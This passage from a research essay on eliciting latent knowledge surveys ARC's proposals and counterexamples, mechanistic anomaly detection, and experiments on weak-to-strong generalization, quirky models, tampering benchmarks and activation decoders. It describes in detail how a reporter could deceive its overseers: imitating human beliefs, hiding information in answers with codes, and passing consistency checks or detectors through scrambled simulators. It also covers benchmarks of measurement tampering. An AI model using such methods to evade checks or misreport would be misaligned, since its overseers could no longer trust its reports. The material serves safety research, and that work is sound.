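Cheating this way takes work, because the reporter has to find out how the person is mistaken. Running a huge predictor on many inputs would take a lot of computation, but a model slightly better than the person's might reveal the same mistakes. If the human model has size $N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, the reporter could run a model of size $2N$ many times and still do far less computation than the direct translator.

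Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Putnam's argument raises a similar doubt, because many interpretations can pass a test of consistency alone. Christiano and colleagues are much less sure that cheating is always easy, and think some other consistency check might give the direct translator a large advantage.

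### Making translation pay for itself

Christiano had another idea in 2021, before the SmartVault work appeared. A predictor that models the world has to include a model of people. Once you know how English describes the world, you also know a good deal about how English speakers will answer questions. So a description of the translation could shorten the model of people, perhaps by at least the description's own length.

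Let $K$ be the number of bits needed to describe something. Let $W$ be the predictor's model of the world with a gap where people belong, and $H$ the model of people that fills it. Let $T$ be the translation, and $M$ a short routine that looks up what the modeled people would say. A predictor with a human simulator attached costs

$$K(W)+K(H)+K(M).$$

Christiano would instead build a network that produces both answers. First you specify $W$, $T$ and $M$. Then you fill in $H$, considering only models of people whose answers agree with the translation on a set of easy questions. The cost becomes

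$$K(W)+K(T)+K(M)+K(H\mid T\text{ and }M\text{ agree}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model of people takes 100,000 bits, the translation 8,000 and the lookup routine 500. Not counting $W$, which both designs need, the human simulator takes 100,500 bits. If requiring agreement rules out all but one in $2^{8000}$ of the possible models of people, specifying the right one among those left takes 92,000 bits. The new design then takes $8{,}000+500+92{,}000$ bits, which is also 100,500.

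At best, this removes the human simulator's advantage. To break the resulting tie, Christiano proposed adding labels from a more careful process that catches some of ordinary people's mistakes. A reporter that imitated ordinary people would repeat those mistakes. Imitating the careful process would avoid them, but he hoped this would take more bits. If it doesn't, the scheme fails for the same reason better labels did.

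*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after working on the proposal with Christiano, found many problems with the first step. Someone has to specify which parts of the network to fill in first, which takes bits. A worse problem is that the design lets a model save bits by satisfying *any* condition, not just agreement between the two answers. A bad model could leave its whole picture of the world until the second stage and require that picture to predict the second half of each training example from the first half. This condition might determine most of the picture, including how people use language.

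The honest design could require agreement too. But if predicting the data already determines how people talk, requiring agreement saves few additional bits, and the translation then takes more bits to specify than it saves.

Checking the condition on every possible input, instead of only the training data, would make that attack harder but allow new ones. You can't require people to give correct answers about situations they could never understand, so you need a rule for which situations count. One cheat is to alter the modeled people slightly so that complicated situations never arise. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, nobody has to specify how people that old would answer. A more extreme cheat is to model people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", so that the agreement requirement never applies. These people wouldn't fit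 the training data, but the possibility of modeling them means that requiring agreement may save far fewer bits than the argument needs. Hubinger considered this problem basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

Christiano found a different difficulty in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The original argument assumed that the human simulator was cheap because the predictor already contained people. But simulation might be cheap even without them, if describing the human model of the world takes fewer bits than describing the translation into it. The comparison is then between

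$$K(\text{translation})\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\text{human world model}\mid\text{it fits the predictor's}).$$

The condition on the right is there because both models describe the same world and should make similar predictions in ordinary cases. People may have arrived at their picture of the world by looking for simple models that predict well. If so, searching for a simple model that fits ordinary cases is an excellent way to find that picture. There is no similar reason to expect a random simple translation to produce the human picture, so translation could easily be more complex. Christiano thought the argument was shaky but concluded that the problem was real.

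He considered making the observations so complicated that translating would be easier for a reporter than simulating someone interpreting them. AI assistants might do this by designing ever more ingenious sensors. But building new sensors to extract a fact the model had already inferred seemed odd to him. Even a smart assistant might also run out of ideas beyond making the cameras smaller, and the complexity would then stop growing.

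A later version of the proposal compresses the reporter too. You could describe a diamond as some rare configuration found in the earth's mantle that is hard and sparkly, rather than spell out what it is in terms of quarks, and then search for a configuration that matches everything else people believe about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to pick it out, while the human simulator would have to include them all. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the initial description has to exclude the human simulator, or the search could find that instead. A learning algorithm could look for a suitable description, but nobody knows whether one exists.

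### Letting people play the training game

Some of these penalties might partly succeed. In the example of the thief who decides late, the bad reporter may still translate when that is the fastest way to answer, but it stops early whenever it can predict what people will believe. Training would then have produced a translation mixed with a misleading shortcut.

If developers knew every shortcut, they could search for whatever had to be added to get the best score, which would be the translation, and then remove the shortcuts before asking real questions. They won't know them all in advance. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest combining the penalties with imitative generalization:

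1. Amplified humans play the same game as the reporter. They try to match the labels while keeping the penalty low.
2. A search looks for information that helps them play well, which could include both the translation and the shortcuts.
3. When people want true answers, they keep the translation and ignore the shortcuts.

Nothing in training pushes a network to take the third step, since both parts were trained only to get a good score. People have a reason to take it because they know why they were playing. But they would have to recognize which aids are shortcuts, and the search would have to present the aids in a form people can use. That could take far more resources than letting a network use them directly. The authors thought it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to give this hybrid a usable starting point.

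Another hybrid involves a predictor that contains its own learner or planner. Suppose the predictor builds a new model of its surroundings each time it runs. To answer honestly, the reporter would have to solve the whole problem again inside the predictor by training an inner reporter for that new model. Ordinary training does not favor this, because predicting what people would say also scores well.

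With imitative generalization, people would instead use the search to locate the inner learner. They could then apply to it whatever method they use on the outside, and train a network on the resulting answers. For a planner with a fixed inner model, the search might find that model directly, as in the plan for Cakey. Either way, people would still need a way to translate the inner model, so this hybrid can only extend a solution they already have for the original problem.

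### Proposals from the 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new training strategies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples the center had already listed. The center then looked for new counterexamples and found them for every family of winning proposals, though some of these counterexamples require more pessimistic assumptions than others.

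Several entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, so they proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable, so its answers can vary a great deal without being more truthful.

Rewarding answers that help another AI seems stronger, because random stories shouldn't help with anything. But a reporter could still earn the reward by using the hidden codes described earlier. Entrants tried to block these codes by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring answers to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that a code could use facts the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could avoid obviously irrelevant questions,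 but when tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle even whether it occurred. A reporter could use its answer to that question to send information about something else.

Other proposals tried to recognize the human simulator by what it contains. If you can easily adapt part of a reporter to predict people's behavior, the reporter probably contains a model of people. This test fails if training produces a scrambled human simulator. Many researchers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that you can run it but learn nothing from its code. Much weaker scrambling would make the proposals in the contest fail, and the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a reporter that translates.

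Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. In a series of thefts, for example, a fake screen might take one second to go up in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator would give nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer would suddenly change to "the diamond is safe". Christiano had considered a similar idea in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, with the example of a camera that shows a cat that isn't there.

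To use this idea, you have to know which of the predictor's internal states represent similar situations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but can reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answer should change abruptly. Physical outcomes can also change abruptly, since a slight change in a ball's momentum may decide which side of an obstacle it lands on.

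Abram Demski suggested testing the reporter with hypothetical changes. You make the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and check whether the other answers still make sense. For example, if you change "the diamond is in the room" to "the diamond is gone", the reporter shouldn't say that a guard is admiring it. This rewards a reporter for using the predictor's own causal structure, which looks like a good way to rule out made-up interpretations.

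The counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor for interference. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person's answers. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a hypothetical situation and simulates a person answering questions about that situation. Changing the code takes less interference than changing the predictor's knowledge of the diamond, so the test selects the fake change.

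Three other groups of proposals have similar weaknesses:

| Proposal | Why it might favor translation | How imitation could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but not reproduce the video | A human simulator needs the video | The compressor simulates a person first and stores only that person's beliefs |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, and penalize only the changes between them | The first reporter is honest, and small updates should keep it honest | A predictor starts to use a new kind of model, and simulating people is the cheapest way to cover it |
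| Train on increasingly careful judges and extrapolate | The judgments should approach the truth | The reporter learns to imitate a judge slightly better than any in training, who still misses some tampering |

Compression may be the hardest of these to defeat in practice. The most obvious version of its counterexample has to list every possible world, and nobody has shown that there is one that needs little computation. The series of predictors matters because many machine-learning researchers hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The counterexample to this approach suggests that such a system could stay honest about everything it represents in the old way while imitating people about what it represents in the new way.

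Training several reporters and accepting only answers they agree on doesn't solve the problem either, since most or all of them could be human simulators. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would instead train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is probably giving the answers a person would give. A report of tampering that a person wouldn't have made therefore deserves attention, even if only one reporter makes it. This argument fails if training rewards the reporters for reporting tampering or for differing from one another.

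### From penalties to explanations

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) expresses most interest in an approach that looks at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will usually still be there at minute 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, the direct translator is consistent because its answers reflect this connection. The human simulator is consistent because it looks for a story that people would find coherent. Its answers may fit human expectations equally well, but they are much weaker evidence that it has found the right correspondence.

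Lewis's reply to Putnam is somewhat similar. It uses a fact about the world to choose among interpretations that fit equally well, while this approach uses a fact about the predictor. The authors had no definition of a "reason" and admitted that the idea was vague.

They were nevertheless optimistic. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training loss that favored the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their methods seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano, who gave a 50 percent chance of a worst-case solution, also gave a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. The contest a few weeks later produced useful variations, but the Alignment Research Center found that most entries explored approaches it had already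 considered.

The center later developed the idea of reasons. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, studies *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Christiano also described how such arguments could help protect a diamond in a vault without translating anything. Developers would explain why the predictor's output shows the diamond on camera in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction about a new plan. If the diamond appears in that prediction for a different reason, they can reject the plan without knowing which variables represent the diamond.

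This approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, replaces the search for a translation with a search for explanations. Finding explanations has also proved difficult, and much of the center's later work has addressed basic questions about how to estimate what a network will do. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Their methods did better than running the models on random inputs, but the best ones still relied on sampling, with inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely. In 2025, the center made matching or outperforming random sampling by reasoning from a network's structure one of its main goals.

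## Whether trained models imitate their supervisors' mistakes

The counterexamples to these training strategies describe behavior a network could learn, and only experiments can show whether real networks learn it. Christiano proposed such an experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), a few months before the SmartVault work appeared.

He suggested starting with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. To predict French well, it has to use grammar, the meanings of words, and tone. Trainers would then teach it to answer English questions about French sentences, correcting its answers about grammar and definitions but pretending they couldn't check its answers about tone. Afterwards, bilingual speakers would grade the answers about tone. Since tone might be harder than grammar, the best comparison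 is between the answers about tone from two models, only one of which was trained on such questions.

Christiano guessed that this would fail unless the trainers also rewarded plausible answers. Someone who can't judge tone can still tell that a dictionary definition doesn't answer "Is the author angry or sad?" A model that gives plausible answers either uses what it learned about tone or has learned to produce answers that only sound convincing.

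He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent. He didn't expect models of that time to become human simulators, so he thought any failure would probably have more ordinary causes. He also worried that the test was too easy, because people often discuss French sentences honestly online and rarely write convincing nonsense about them. A better test would use a model that plays Go or StarCraft and has to explain a game it has never read about.

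### Strong students with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran a related experiment on a much larger scale, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 standard language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

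They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score zero.

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 percent when student and supervisor were close in size. On the ChatGPT task, students usually recovered about 10 percent.

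So the students did more than imitate, but they also copied some mistakes. A student that got everything right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than that. Here is an example with invented numbers for 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

| | Supervisor right (700 questions) | Supervisor wrong (300 questions) | Total |
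|---|---|---|---|
| Student agrees with the supervisor | 665 | 165 | 830 |
| Student answers correctly | 665 | 135 | 800 |

If the ceiling is 90 percent, this student has recovered half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling while repeating more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The share of repeated mistakes matters more to a vault owner who cares most about the cases that fool people.

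When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. When the two models differed most in size, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

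Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones. This seems to contradict the worry that more capable models will be better at simulating their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues point out that the students' earlier training had not taught them to predict small language models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

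The researchers tested this explanation by building a supervisor that the student could imitate exactly. Both were simple classifiers that read a list of numbers representing a science question, but the supervisor used only the first part of the list and the student used all of it. The student did little better than the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

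This supports the theoretical claim that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. It also suggests that the main results depend a good deal on the kind of mistakes small language models make. In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled the longest questions, and students learned that pattern much faster than a real weak model's errors.

Later theory gives similar reasons for the students' success. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), one framework attributes it to the student's inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student that trains for too long will overfit the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that existing explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularization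 or early stopping. It examines whether the student needs one by studying a case of linear regression in which both models choose from the same set of functions and the student trains without stopping early.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the basic method often leaves the strong model less accurate than its weak supervisors when the test questions differ from the training questions. Their alternative learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it outperformed other methods by more than 30 percent on unfamiliar data. Supervisors and their examples also often have systematic biases, like the snow in Barnes's imaginary husky photographs, but earlier work generally assumed clean data, according to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025). The paper proposes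 training the strong model again on the examples it is most confident about.

These findings limit how far the 2023 result applies to the vault, where people label easy plans and the reporter has to judge much stranger ones. Burns and colleagues ran one experiment closer to that situation, training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

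### What a model knows when it answers as Bob

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one. To study this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, when the name was "Bob", a model trained on addition would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions.

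They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to find either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output. These match on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's, so testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which one it learned.

Probes in the models' middle layers usually found the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 and probes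 trained on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75 percent of the gap between them. Recovery ranged from 92 percent for whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere to 40 percent for a set of science questions.

A detector in the style of mechanistic anomaly detection had a different task, distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It was fitted to activations from Alice's easy questions, with no examples of the mistakes, and reached an AUROC of 0.95.

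This is good evidence that training on labels from easy cases can sometimes recover the truth rather than an imitation of the model's output. But each model had learned to give correct answers for Alice, so its training favored representing those answers clearly. If a predictor was never rewarded for answering questions about diamonds, the answers might be much harder to extract from it.

More recent experiments also recover knowledge that a model can express but withholds. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods on a range of models that state things they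 believe to be false. The best methods used prompts that encourage honesty and additional training on general examples that discourage deception. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

### A diamond in a Python list

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into a programming task. The vault is a Python list that starts with an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three checks test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description contains "Diamond". The code can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for example by leaving a hard rock in its place and rewriting the functions that report shine and print the description.

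The training data included 5,000 trusted examples with no successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted examples, every check passed although the diamond was gone. The researchers gave each method the code and the check results but withheld the correct answers for the untrusted examples, which represented cases that an imaginary supervisor could not judge. They scored each method on whether it ranked real successes above fake ones.

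The most direct method is to train a model on the trusted examples and hope that it learns about the diamond instead of the checks. Another uses examples where the checks disagree, which suggests that somebody tampered with only some of them. A probe learns to recognize those examples, and may then also recognize tampering that fooled all the checks. The researchers tried these and other methods on four datasets:

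| Dataset | How a failure can look like a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code makes a vault without a diamond pass three checks | Four methods beat simple training |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story convinces an auditor that it made a profit | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits to a text imitate the edits that a certain condition would trigger | The tampering probe beat simple training but fell well short of the ceiling |
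| Function correctness | A faulty program passes its tests | No method got much closer to the ceiling than simple training |

On the diamonds, the paper's discussion places the best methods well below a probe trained on the hidden answers, but its summary table describes them as close to that probe. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

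These datasets are closer to the original problem than the weak-to-strong experiments, because success requires separating a fact from several measurements of it. But the researchers created the tampering themselves instead of training an AI system to do it, and they consider the diamond dataset the least realistic of the four.

### Answering from activations or from the text

A probe answers one fixed question. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which a language model, the *decoder*, learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The decoder is close to what Christiano and colleagues call a reporter.

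*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers train a decoder. They use a prompt to give the target model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, and record the resulting activations. A separate language model writes questions and answers about the attribute, and the decoder learns to give those answers from the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems very different from those in training.

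A decoder could answer correctly without learning anything about what the target model computed. If the activations preserve the original text, the decoder can reconstruct that text and answer from its own knowledge. It would then resemble the human simulator, except that it would use the text instead of the video.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked for this in three ways. First, they compared a decoder trained on LatentQA with the same language model reading the original text, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the decoder averaged 61 percent and the model reading the text averaged 68 percent.

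Next, they trained a network to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy did about as well as the decoder on most of the question sets. Finally, they tested cases involving facts stored in the decoder but not in the target. The decoder often answered with these facts and attributed them to the target. Good scores on the earlier tests were therefore weak evidence that a decoder had translated anything.

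In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions that a decoder couldn't answer this way. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. For example, the activations might show why the model is about to abandon an approach before it has written anything about doing so.

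Training on these questions, along with some other changes, raised the score on the team's own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is chance. There was also some evidence that activations contain information that the text doesn't. An earlier decoder, which saw activations from the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged 2.1 out of 5 on questions about why a model was about to change course. That score is low, but higher than the target model's when it was asked with the full text available.

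The improved decoders still often make up answers. When one had to identify a secret word, it was right 47 percent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94 percent, but only 19 percent of cases met that threshold. This filter helps because made-up answers tend to vary between attempts. It would help much less against a human simulator, which would make the same mistake every time.

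Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations in words without anyone supplying the correct descriptions. These networks compress an activation into text and then reconstruct the activation from that text. Training would reward a description for how much of the activation it preserves, which could also encourage the network to hide information in the text using a code. The same risk arises in designs where one component sees only another's answers.

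### What a model is ready to put into words

A reporter can only translate what it can reach, so it matters how much of a model's internal state corresponds to words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

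$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could talk about in many situations from words it is about to say in one particular situation.

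In Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists included words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Some of these words showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. When the researchers suppressed this set of states, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

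Most of the model's features lay outside this set. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these features to the brain activity that adjusts your posture while you read. The method is also incomplete, because in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

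The research suggests that a model can report some of its intermediate conclusions, and that these conclusions affect its reasoning. But the method finds internal states by their effect on the words the model produces, so a concept with no human word would be hard to detect. The method also can't show whether a state that makes the model more likely to say "diamond" tracks the diamond itself or what people would believe about it.

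### Building a test with a real mismatch

All of these experiments need correct answers to score against. Burns and colleagues used existing datasets, Roger and colleagues could inspect the Python list, and Bauer and colleagues could read what the model wrote next. Mallen and colleagues explain that testing on questions that human experts can't answer is impractical, because nobody would know which answers were right. So the questions concern things people already understand, such as sums, sentiment and capital cities. The models had also learned mostly from human writing, so they had probably encountered those concepts in roughly the form people use.

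A test could get around this by giving the supervisor less information than the experimenters have. The Game of Life would suit such a test well. The predictor would learn to predict individual cells, while the supervisor would be a program that receives only the totals over large blocks and interprets them using its own theory of objects. The experimenters could see the whole board, so they would know whether a glider had crossed a region even when the supervisor was wrong.

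Such a test would need several things:

- **A predictor that has not learned the supervisor's concepts from its data.** The experimenters would also have to check that it hasn't developed them on its own, for instance by testing whether a simple probe can find gliders.
- **A supervisor that is easy to imitate.** The predictor should have seen enough of the supervisor's behavior to predict it well, since this is the advantage that earlier students lacked.
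- **Correct labels on ordinary boards, and hidden test boards where the totals mislead.** The experimenters could add systematic labeling errors later to measure their effect separately.
- **Adjustable difficulty.** The experimenters could enlarge the patterns, which makes translation costlier than imitation, and see whether training switches to imitation at some point.
- **A comparison with a reporter that sees only the totals.** This would reveal whether the main reporter uses the predictor's other knowledge at all.

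The score should count only the boards where a direct translator and a simulator of the supervisor would give different answers. If 50 boards in 10,000 are misleading, a perfect simulator would score 99.5 percent on the full set despite getting all 50 misleading boards wrong.

Some existing experiments have part of this design. Burns and colleagues used an older image classifier to supervise a network that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time and the student 64.2 percent. The same network trained on correct labels reached 74.9 percent, so the student recovered about 42 percent of the gap. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the labels before, but the categories were ordinary kinds of objects, which tend to stand out in photographs. Grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero that were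 new to people, but nobody trained a reporter on their judgments.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch between two networks' internal formats by training Ministral to answer questions from Llama's activations. Its accuracy on the six sets of facts ranged from 0 to 20 percent, compared with 41 to 84 percent when Llama answered from its own activations. Both models have the concept of a currency, so the difficulty probably lay in how they represent it. The Ministral test used activations from only one layer, and more training might improve the result. But a reporter for an alien predictor would have to overcome a difference in format like this one as well as any difference in concepts.
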